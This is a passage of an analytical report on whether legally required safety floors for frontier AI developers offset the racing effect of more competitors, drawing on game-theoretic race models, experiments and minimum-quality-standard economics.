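# Mandatory Safety Floors and the Number of Competing AI Firms

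## What a safety floor is and why the number of AI firms matters

A safety floor is a minimum level of safety that the law requires of every covered firm, whatever its rivals do. Legislators have begun to write floors for frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One argument for these floors is based on models of AI development as a race. In several such models, each firm takes less care when there are more competitors, and a floor looks like a way to avoid that harm without reducing the number of firms.

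Suppose a country with three frontier developers adopts a policy that raises the number to eight, such as an antitrust break-up or a programme of cheap computing power. Would safety fall, and if so, would a binding minimum prevent the fall? These numbers are realistic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, December 2026) named six firms with dated commitments under a White House accord: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

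If a safety floor keeps the number of firms from affecting safety, an antitrust authority can leave safety out when deciding whether to break up a firm or block a merger. If it does not, each extra developer reduces safety, and someone has to weigh that loss against lower prices and less concentrated power. Brookings' commentary *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), published while US antitrust agencies were investigating AI deals, called for a competitive market together with enforceable, uniform safety standards.

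### The racing effect

The racing effect is the fall in each firm's safety caused by competition to be first, and in particular by adding competitors. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, described the mechanism in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They imagine several companies working on a similar system, each preferring first place to second and second to third. Careful development takes time and money that could be spent on going faster. A company that cuts its testing improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs too.

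Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, describes the same process in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*. In his example, Company A tests for six months, while Company B tests for three, launches first and takes market share. Company A then cuts its testing to three months in the next cycle, and later to two and then one. The idea is now standard. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list race dynamics among the conditions that make every other kind of AI risk worse.

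The mechanism depends on an advantage to being early, and Askell and colleagues concede that this advantage may be small. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and wait for the market and the rules to settle, and in some industries they do better than the pioneers. Competition can also improve safety where buyers can see it and will pay for it. Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers of advanced AI can judge safety, because even specialists struggle to measure how safe these systems are.

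There is also a gap between "competition lowers safety" and "eight competitors are worse than three". Askell and colleagues argue for the former and leave the effect of "how many entities are developing AI" to later research. A small game in their paper does suggest one way the number could matter. Two firms each choose to be careful or to cut corners. Write *a* for a firm's payoff when both are careful, *b* when it is careful and its rival is not, *c* when it cuts corners and its rival is careful, and *d* when both cut corners. If *p* is the probability that the rival is careful, care is the better choice when

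*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

For illustration, let *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2. Being careful is then the better choice when *p* is above two thirds. Suppose there are more firms, and one corner-cutter is enough to spoil the outcome for the careful ones. If each rival is independently careful with probability 0.9, the probability that all rivals are careful is 0.81 for a firm with two rivals and 0.48 for a firm with seven. Three firms would therefore stay careful and eight would not, even though each firm is as trustworthy as before.

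A law can change this by penalizing any firm that cuts corners. If the expected penalty (its size times the chance of detection) is more than 2, taking care is the better choice at every value of *p*, even zero, so the number of rivals no longer affects the decision. This is how a safety floor is meant to work in its simplest form, but real firms choose among many degrees of care, and the chance of detection may be low.

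### Level, process and disclosure floors

Safety floors differ in what they require. A level floor sets how safe the product must be. For example, a car's brakes must stop it within a certain distance, however the maker designs them. A process floor requires certain steps but not a particular result. A school that must hold a fire drill every term has complied even if the building empties slowly. A disclosure floor requires a firm to publish or report what it does, but doesn't dictate what it does. A restaurant that must print calorie counts can still serve any dish.

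Actual rules tend to mix the three. The New York bill, as Bores described it before the governor signed it, would have required companies to write and follow a safety plan (process), publish the plan and report serious incidents (disclosure), and hold back any model they found unreasonably dangerous in their own tests. That last duty is a level floor, but the company does the measuring. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which had passed by early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet standards set by the government. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, although it too would create a regulator that could block dangerous models.

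The White House accord is not a safety floor. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) described it as voluntary, and President Trump praised the companies that day for their "self-policing".

The kind of floor affects how much competition can still reduce safety. Under a disclosure floor, a firm may do very little as long as it discloses this, so any pressure to do more has to come from customers, investors or officials who read the disclosures and react. Under a process floor, every firm must take the required step, but a firm can rush it. A level floor prohibits safety below a set level, which makes it the natural candidate for neutralizing the effect of competition. It is also the hardest to write because someone has to measure safety, and Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who cannot assess a system's risk may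 set their demands too high or too low.

Economists call a safety floor binding when it is higher than the level of safety a firm would have chosen without it. A rule can be legally enforceable without binding in this sense. For example, a speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour on a farm track doesn't change how anyone drives. Whether a floor binds also depends on how hard firms are competing. A floor that makes no difference to three developers under little competitive pressure may bind when eight are racing each other.

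### Two meanings of "neutralize"

People who say that regulation would solve the problem of racing may mean that a floor raises safety at any given number of firms. They may also mean that it flattens the relation between the number of firms and safety, so that going from three developers to eight reduces safety little or not at all. Only in the second case does the floor neutralize the effect of adding firms.

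As a made-up example, suppose safety is scored from 0 to 1 and that, without any rule, each firm would choose 0.70 if three firms compete and 0.40 if eight do. With a perfectly enforced floor, a firm's safety is the floor or the level it would have chosen anyway, whichever is higher.

| Rule | Each of three firms | Each of eight firms | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Floor at 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
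| Floor at 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Floor at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Floor at 0.80, covering half of all precautions | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Required step that adds 0.10 at every firm | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A required step that adds the same amount everywhere makes the world safer and leaves the racing effect exactly as large as before. A process floor could easily work like this, if for instance every firm must run an audit that catches the same mistakes and then races as hard as ever on everything else. The floor at 0.50 is an intermediate case. It rescues part of what the extra competitors would have cost and does nothing for the three firms, who were above it already. (The row for partial coverage assumes that firms do not respond by cutting further where the law is silent, which may be generous.)

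The distinction affects how to read the evidence. Bores points to New York's cybersecurity laws, which require reasonable security measures and notice of breaches. He reports that the state's attorney general has won settlements and lawsuits under them, and that Wall Street did not move away. If he is right that New Yorkers' data is safer as a result, his example supports the claim that a floor raises safety. Support for flattening would require evidence that security used to be worse in the more crowded parts of the market, and that the difference shrank once the laws applied.

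A safety floor on each firm does not stop the total risk from growing with the number of firms. If every developer independently runs a 1% risk of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is about 3% with three developers and nearly 8% with eight. How much this matters depends on whether the danger comes from every firm's systems or mainly from those of the firm that wins.

### The comparison with medicine and aviation

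The hope that law can flatten the curve rests on a comparison with older industries, and Askell and colleagues made an early version of that comparison for AI. They asked why, if speed to market tempts firms to skimp on safety, there isn't a race to the bottom in every industry, including pharmaceuticals. Their "most plausible explanation" is that established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures. External regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces have together raised the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept. In their account, government regulation contributes by removing the option to underinvest in safety or by making underinvestment more expensive.

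This short passage gives the case for floors less support than one might expect. It credits four mechanisms at once, so it cannot show what regulation would do without the other three. The paper offers no data on drug safety and no comparison between crowded and uncrowded markets. According to a footnote, the best strategy in such races may not be to seek a big technical lead, or some unidentified factor may keep firms careful. The paper mentions aviation only as an example of consumer ignorance, since consumers cannot judge the safety of aviation software for themselves. The claim that airlines stay safe under heavy competition because of their safety code is a natural extension, but it needs its own evidence.

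The paper also gives reasons why AI might be a harder case. Regulators would need to understand the technology in detail, and slow rules could lag behind it. But if AI advances in sudden leaps, lawsuits and customer reactions may come too late to influence anyone, which would make safeguards that apply before the harm comparatively more useful.

### Who wants mandatory rules

Some of the competing firms now ask for rules. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory requirements, including evaluations that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it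 adjourns*). President Trump rejects new restrictions, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would hand the advantage to China (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). Other critics suspect that the large firms want rules that entrench them (e.g. Bolt, 2026, *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly*).

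### What would have to be true

A floor neutralizes the number of firms only if five conditions hold together. What follows tests each of them.

1. The floor is high enough. For complete flattening it must lie at or above what firms would choose even in the less crowded market. In the table, a floor at 0.50 leaves two thirds of the fall in place.
2. It covers what matters. If the law fixes testing before release and ignores the security of the model, a hurried firm can save its time on security.
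3. Someone checks it honestly. The assessor, meaning whoever checks whether a firm meets the floor, must be able to find a shortfall and must have no reason to overlook one.
4. It binds every racer. An exempt rival, a competitor in the same race whom the floor does not bind, can go on setting the pace from abroad. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so national rules may lead governments to compete for them.
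5. It does not itself remove the racers. If the cost of compliance drives eight firms back to three, safety may well stay high, but the policy that set out to create eight firms has failed.

These conditions can conflict. Raising the floor enough to constrain firms in a market of three makes compliance more expensive, which may push out the smaller developers. It also increases what a firm gains by deceiving its assessor or moving abroad. A legislator who lowers the floor to avoid these effects may be left with a rule that every firm already satisfies.

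## How more competitors can lower safety when nothing is required

A safety floor can neutralize the racing effect only if that effect exists. The claim that extra competitors reduce safety rests mainly on formal models. The best known, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), is also one of the simplest. It models a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which a team can get ahead by skimping on precautions.

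### A race with one winner

Each of *n* teams gets a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

The number *μ* measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is enough for the weakest possible team to catch up with the strongest if *μ* is 1, but closes only a fifth of the gap if *μ* is 5.

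A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own choice. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

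Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In 2013 the authors thought this was close to the real situation, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s*, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is *ε·se*/*μ*.
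- In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*.

Teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, which gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller.

In this version of the race, an extra rival leaves the reward for cutting corners unchanged but makes each team less likely to be the one whose system gets built, so each team expects to lose less from its own carelessness. Every team still chooses complete safety as long as *n* is no larger than *μ*/*e*. Ten teams can therefore race without any risk when *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, but two teams produce an even chance of disaster when *μ* = *e* = 1.

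Now suppose every team knows every capability. The most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety at least Δ below the leader's, which would give it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking stops being worthwhile when these are equal, so the leader can afford

*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller.

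Here *n* affects safety only through the top team's lead over the second. More teams tend to shrink that lead, which averages *μ*/(*n* + 1) when capabilities are random, and a smaller lead is more dangerous. A newcomer far behind the top two changes nothing, but splitting one dominant firm into two equals would be about the worst case.

In the remaining version, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), again capped at 1, so only the weaker teams take risks. Adding a team has two opposite effects. It raises the capability a team needs before it chooses to be completely safe. But it also makes the winner less likely to be weak, because capabilities are drawn at random and the most capable team always wins. When *μ* is high enough, the second effect can outweigh the first, and adding teams then makes disaster less likely.

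The table gives the probability of disaster from the formulas for all three versions.

| Teams | No capabilities known, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | Own known | All known | No capabilities known, *μ* = 5, *e* = 0.5 | Own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The exception holds only in a narrow range of cases. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk with private knowledge falls until there are four teams, then rises because with enough rivals even quite capable teams start to cut corners. Going from three teams to eight would roughly triple the risk, from 1.6% to 4.8%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think that dividing them would help only in very specific situations.

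Their other surprising result is that the teams are always safest when nobody knows anything about capabilities. In the right half of the table, public knowledge is much more dangerous than private knowledge. This could matter for safety floors that require disclosure, to the extent that disclosures reveal how close rivals are. But the result depends on how the race is modelled. Emery-Xu, in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, finds public information less risky than private, except in highly decisive races.

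Two features of the Armstrong model limit what we can infer from it about competition policy. Each additional team in the model brings new capability of its own, whereas breaking up a firm divides the people and computers it already had. Precautions in the model also only slow teams down, since the teams have no budgets that precautions could use up.

### Dividing resources and adding them

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if a fixed pool of industry resources is spread over more firms, they put more of it into speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely once AGI arrives.

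There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that making the catastrophe larger does not slow anyone down, because it enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy. If that is right, convincing developers that the danger is great would not be enough to stop them.

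The critical number also affects whether subsidies raise or lower the risk. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. In a market with few firms, it can still lower the risk because the firms spend part of the extra resources on safety, but in a crowded market it raises the risk. The two policies imagined at the start therefore differ even if both end with eight firms, because a break-up divides existing resources among more firms, while a programme of cheap computing power adds to the total.

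*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) looks at the case where each new lab brings its own computing power. A lab chooses how much of it to use to make its models more capable, with safety research fixed at 5%. Two forces push the lab to go too fast. It may win a commercial prize by arriving before its rivals, which Gan calls the contest, and it bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality.

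Delay is useful in this model because safety knowledge accumulates in the meantime. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

*nr* + *κ*(*n* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how far a head start improves the odds of the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of what the industry is worth. Under a common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff, the hurdle is just *r*. For three labs Gan's numbers are 0.25% a month for ordinary impatience, 0.50% for the hazard externality and 7.5% for the contest. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

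| Labs | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |

(The takeoff period runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.)

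The contest and the hazard externality multiply each other's effects, so there is no single correct figure for the contest's share of the damage. The share depends on which one is removed first. If Gan removes the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total drop to the level under the common rule. If Gan removes the externality first, the probability falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the drop. The average across the two orders is 65%. In a milder scenario, where racing at full speed carries a 25% risk, the average is 44%.

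These magnitudes are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set *κ* so that three labs would choose to spend exactly half of their computing power on capability. The steep rise between two labs and four depends on that value of *κ*. Gan also divides a given industry hazard among the labs, so adding a lab affects risk only through incentives. If each lab instead has its own fixed hazard, labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which range from one lab to five.

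### Releasing too early or too late

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that rivalry can also lead a firm to release a finished model too early or too late. The paper considers two firms over two periods. A firm can release in the first period and learn from the market whether its product is safe, or it can test privately and release in the second. If a product released early turns out to be unsafe, the firm pays for the harm and withdraws it. If the product is safe, the firm keeps more than half of the market when its rival releases in the second period.

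A hypothetical example shows how this leads to a rush to release. Suppose the technology has a 0.2 chance of being unsafe, the same for both firms because their systems are so alike. A safe product earns 1 per period across the whole market, an unsafe one costs 5 in liability, and testing is perfect. Early release then loses 0.2 on average in the first period (0.8 in profit less 1.0 in liability), so firms acting together would wait.

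Suppose a firm that releases early keeps 80% of the market. If it releases before its rival, it gains an extra 30% of the market in the second period, worth 0.24 on average. This exceeds the loss of 0.2, so both firms release early. If an early firm keeps only 70%, the gain is 0.16, which is too small to justify releasing early alone. But once a rival has released early, a firm loses 0.16 by waiting and 0.1 by releasing early too, since the two firms share the first-period loss. It is then stable for both firms to wait, and also for both to release early. Choi and colleagues call the rush to release early a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out".

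The opposite distortion, which they call insufficient entry, appears when private testing is poor and the technologies are similar. Releasing the product is then the best way to learn whether it is safe, so each firm would like the other to go first. Firms release less in the first period than they would if they maximized joint profit. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, holding the first-mover advantage fixed, the outcome moves from rushing to insufficient entry and then to a region where no firm would release early in any case.

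Choi and colleagues compare two competing firms with the same two acting together, so their results don't directly show what happens when more firms enter the market. The results do suggest that firms are most likely to release systems too early when being first is valuable and rival systems are similar. Choi and colleagues describe both conditions as features of today's AI market, and conclude that direct regulation may be justified because policymakers have few ways to change either.

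### When competition makes firms safer

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In Tsoy's model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency loses money. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximize the whole industry's profit.

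A safer firm has fewer accidents and therefore lower costs, so it takes customers from its rivals. Gan's labs also want to take business from each other, but they win it by being early rather than safe.

Even so, each firm in Tsoy's model chooses a lower level of safety as the number of firms grows, because each sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. If products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and accident costs halve whenever safety data doubles, Tsoy's formulas imply that going from three firms to eight lowers each firm's chosen level by about 23%. Over the same range, the chosen level goes from 29% above the industry's preferred level to 83% above it, but only because the preferred level falls faster.

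The provider, by contrast, invests more when it has more customers, and with enough customers this can raise the safety of the final product. But it may still invest too little, because its fees do not capture the full benefit of that investment. Frontier developers are more like this provider than like the travel agencies, but the model has only one provider.

The most important assumption is who bears the harm from a failure. In Tsoy's model, firms bear the losses from their own accidents, no firm wins by being first, and there is no catastrophic risk. In the Armstrong model, a disaster ruins everyone equally, and precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. Both models can describe the same company. Competition may well lead it to reduce embarrassing chatbot errors but rush its tests for rare and severe dangers, which would mostly harm other people.

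*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) is harder to reconcile with the race models, because the danger there is also catastrophic. Players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens the survival of them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Competition between two players is enough to create the danger, which a single player would not face, but adding more players makes everyone less reckless. This is plausibly because each newcomer lowers a player's chance of winning the prize without removing the threat to its survival. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins. Polborn later co-wrote the 2026 model, which makes different assumptions and finds that fragmentation raises the risk.

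On balance, the models indicate that a racing effect is likely among frontier developers, provided being first is very valuable and the harm is widely shared. The size of the effect differs between models, and its direction can change.

### How people and machines behave in a race

There is less evidence on actual behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 online participants who raced in pairs. In each round a participant chose Safe, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe, which advanced them one and a half and always paid more in that round. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The participant in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of Unsafe choices multiplied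 by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time in each of the other groups. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted safer behaviour at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

In exploratory analysis, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if their rival had done so in the previous round. This fits Bores's story of two companies shortening their tests in response to each other. The evidence for the role of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (*p* =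 0.048 against 0.113). Every race had two players, so the experiment cannot show the effect of adding another competitor. The setback was also a private loss, unlike the shared disaster in most of the models.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, extended the game to three, four and five companies, but with language models as the players. For either of two small OpenAI models, the share of Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of decisions with three, four and five companies, and GPT-5.4-nano did so in 84%, 87% and 84%.

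These figures are very weak evidence about firms. Pham and colleagues do not attribute them to group size, because the payoffs changed as well. When all companies choose Safe, for instance, each earns 0.33 per round in a race of three but loses 0.20 in a race of five. The players also may not have followed the game. A different small model that the team examined closely recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Rewriting the sentence that described a company's attitude to risk could also shift the Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than any difference between three players and five.

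The closest thing to evidence from a real race comes from biology. In *Race to the Bottom: Competition and Quality in Science*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied scientists who compete to be first to publish the three-dimensional structure of a protein. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that includes objective measures of each structure's quality. Hill and Stein estimated in advance how important each structure was likely to be. The more promising structures attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard.

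Hill and Stein found that the drop in quality for important proteins was smaller among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first. This suggests that the drop comes from the race, rather than from important proteins being harder to work on. However, the study measures research quality rather than harm, and a poor structure can be redone later. It also compares more and less promising proteins, with the more promising ones attracting more competition, so it does not directly estimate the effect of going from three rivals to eight.

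## What a uniform floor does to the race

Armstrong and colleagues discuss mergers, trust and agreements between teams, but they do not discuss a legal minimum of safety or include one in their model. The extension below, which is new to this report, adds one.

Suppose the law requires every team to choose a safety level of at least *m*, where *m* is between 0 and 1. The rest of the model stays the same. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *μ* = *e* = 1, the more dangerous of the two cases tabulated earlier.

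### When nobody knows who is ahead

Without a floor, each team chooses *s* = 1/*n* if no team knows any team's capability. Suppose the floor is higher than 1/*n* and every team chooses exactly the level it requires.

- A team that cut its safety by a tiny amount *ε* would gain *ε·m* from winning more often and lose *ε*/*n* from extra disasters. Since *m* is above 1/*n*, it would like to cut, but the law forbids it.
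- A team that raised its safety by *ε* would face the same two amounts with the signs reversed, so it would lose by doing so.

Every team therefore stays at the floor. If the floor is below 1/*n*, teams are already above it, so nothing changes. Safety is the larger of *m* and 1/*n*.

With a floor of *m* = 0.6, the probability of disaster is 0.40 for two, five or ten teams, so the number of firms no longer affects the risk. A floor of *m* = 0.15 changes nothing for two or five teams, which already choose safety levels of 0.50 and 0.20. With ten teams, it lowers the risk from 0.90 to 0.85.

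The result is almost the same if each team knows only its own capability. A floor of 0.6 then gives a risk of 0.38 with two teams and 0.40 with five or ten. The risk is slightly lower with two teams because a team whose capability is above 0.6 chooses to be slightly safer than the law requires when it has only one rival.

### When everybody knows who is ahead

If all capabilities are public and there is no floor, the leader can set its safety level no higher than Δ, its lead over the runner-up. At any higher level, the runner-up would cut its own safety enough to overtake the leader.

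A floor stops the runner-up from going below *m*. The leader can now choose a safety level of Δ + *m* (or 1, if that is smaller), because the runner-up would have to break the law to overtake it. The floor therefore raises the safety of a firm that is already above it.

To get the average risk, weight the leader's risk at each possible lead by how likely that lead is. With *n* teams and capabilities between 0 and 1, a lead of Δ has probability density *n*(1 − Δ)^(*n*−1). The leader's risk is 1 − *m* − Δ while the lead is below 1 − *m*, and zero beyond that. Integrating the product from 0 to 1 − *m* gives

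average risk = 1 − *m* − (1 − *m*^(*n*+1))/(*n* + 1).

For *m* = 0.6 and two teams, this is 0.40 − (1 − 0.216)/3, or about 0.14. The table gives values for other floors and numbers of teams.

| Floor | No capabilities known: 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams | All known: 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
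| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

With public information, a floor of 0.6 makes the race much safer for any number of teams and caps the risk at 0.40. Going from two teams to ten still more than doubles the risk, because more competitors shrink the lead that lets the winner be safer than the law requires.

A floor can also reverse Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information. Teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about where they stand in the race, but with a floor of 0.6 they are safer when they know everything, because a leader that can see it is comfortably ahead uses its lead to be more careful. Disclosure rules might still intensify a race by revealing how close rivals are, but this is less of a worry where a high uniform floor is also in force.

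### How high the floor has to be

When no capabilities are known, the floor *m* must be at least one third to cancel the effect of going from three developers to eight, because three developers would choose that level without a floor. At a floor of one third, the risk is 0.67 with either number of developers. Making the race safe would require a much higher floor.

When all capabilities are known, adding teams raises risk under any floor short of complete safety. A low floor of *m* = 0.15 lowers risk by about 0.15 whatever the number of teams, so going from two teams to ten still raises risk by 0.24, the same as without a floor. The increase shrinks to 0.17 at *m* = 0.6 and to 0.03 at *m* = 0.9.

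The model doesn't help decide how high to set a real floor. In it, precautions only affect who wins, and nobody loses anything if everyone slows down together, so the best floor is always 1. A real floor costs money and delays useful products. Economists have modelled these drawbacks for decades in other settings, and three groups of models are relevant here.

### Firms that are already above the floor

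The oldest group concerns minimum quality standards, such as licensing rules for doctors. Leland showed in 1979 that quality tends to deteriorate in markets where buyers cannot judge it, and that a legal minimum raises welfare in a number of such cases, though it is generally not the ideal remedy. Metzger re-examined the argument in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. He agreed that the deterioration is general and that a standard may or may not be worth having, so poor information alone doesn't justify one. Leland added that an industry setting its own standard will probably set it too high. That fits the suspicion that large AI firms want rules that entrench them, and is a reason to ask who chooses *m*.

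In later models, buyers can see quality and firms respond to each other's choices. Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) models firms that pay a fixed cost to develop a better product and then compete on price. When a standard forces the low-quality seller to improve, its product becomes more like the high-quality one and price competition intensifies. The high-quality seller, which already met the standard, improves its own product to set it apart again. The quality gap still narrows, so prices fall relative to quality and every consumer gains. Ronnen considers the case for standards even stronger when one person's purchase of a better product also benefits others, as with safety products.

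A floor aimed at the worst firm also makes the leader safer in the race with public information. The leader can choose more safety because its rival can no longer undercut it. This differs from Ronnen's model, where the leader improves because the floor has brought its rival too close.

This result may not hold with three firms. The main example is a 1998 model by Scarpa, which *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* (Pezzino, 2006) summarizes and modifies. In Scarpa's model, three firms compete on price. A minimum standard raises the lowest quality, and the middle firm responds by improving too. The top firm then faces stronger competition from below and earns less from being the best, so it lowers its quality to save money, and average quality falls.

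Pezzino got the opposite result after changing one assumption, so that the three firms compete by choosing how much to produce, which is a gentler form of rivalry. For each unit by which the standard raises the lowest quality, the top firm raises its own quality by only about 0.012 units, the middle firm lowers its own by about 0.010, and the average rises.

Average quality and welfare can also move in different directions. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that a mild standard reduces total welfare when two firms compete on quantity. Pezzino found the same for three firms. Consumers gain, but all three firms lose, and their combined losses are larger. In Pezzino's model, a planner who cared only about total welfare would set the standard so high that only one firm remained, which would defeat a policy meant to have eight.

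These models suggest that a safety floor for AI can change the behaviour of firms well above it, in either direction, and that the direction can depend on the number of firms. The models apply less well to catastrophic risk because all except Leland's and Metzger's assume that customers see quality and pay for it. A buyer of an AI system has little reason to pay extra for a lower chance of a disaster that would mostly hit other people.

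### When a floor forbids too much

In a second group of models, speed can be worth some risk. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulate 100 developers who race each other repeatedly and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays for its precautions. An unsafe one moves at a higher speed, *v*, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. One case is a short race for a prize so large that income along the way hardly matters.

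If all developers are unsafe, they reach the prize *v* times as fast, but they keep it only if there is no setback. Safety is therefore better for the developers as a group when the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/*v*, which is 33% at *v* = 1.5.

In a race between two developers, each equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival, safe behaviour does better than unsafe behaviour, and so spreads, only when the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), which is 78% at *v* = 1.5. A safe developer shares the prize with a safe rival and gets nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and shares it with an unsafe one, and is faster in both cases.

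Han and colleagues divide the range into three zones:

- Above 78%, developers are safe without any law, and regulation changes nothing.
- Between 33% and 78%, the group would be better off safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Regulation is needed here.
- Below 33%, the group does better by taking the risk, and a rule against it makes the developers worse off.

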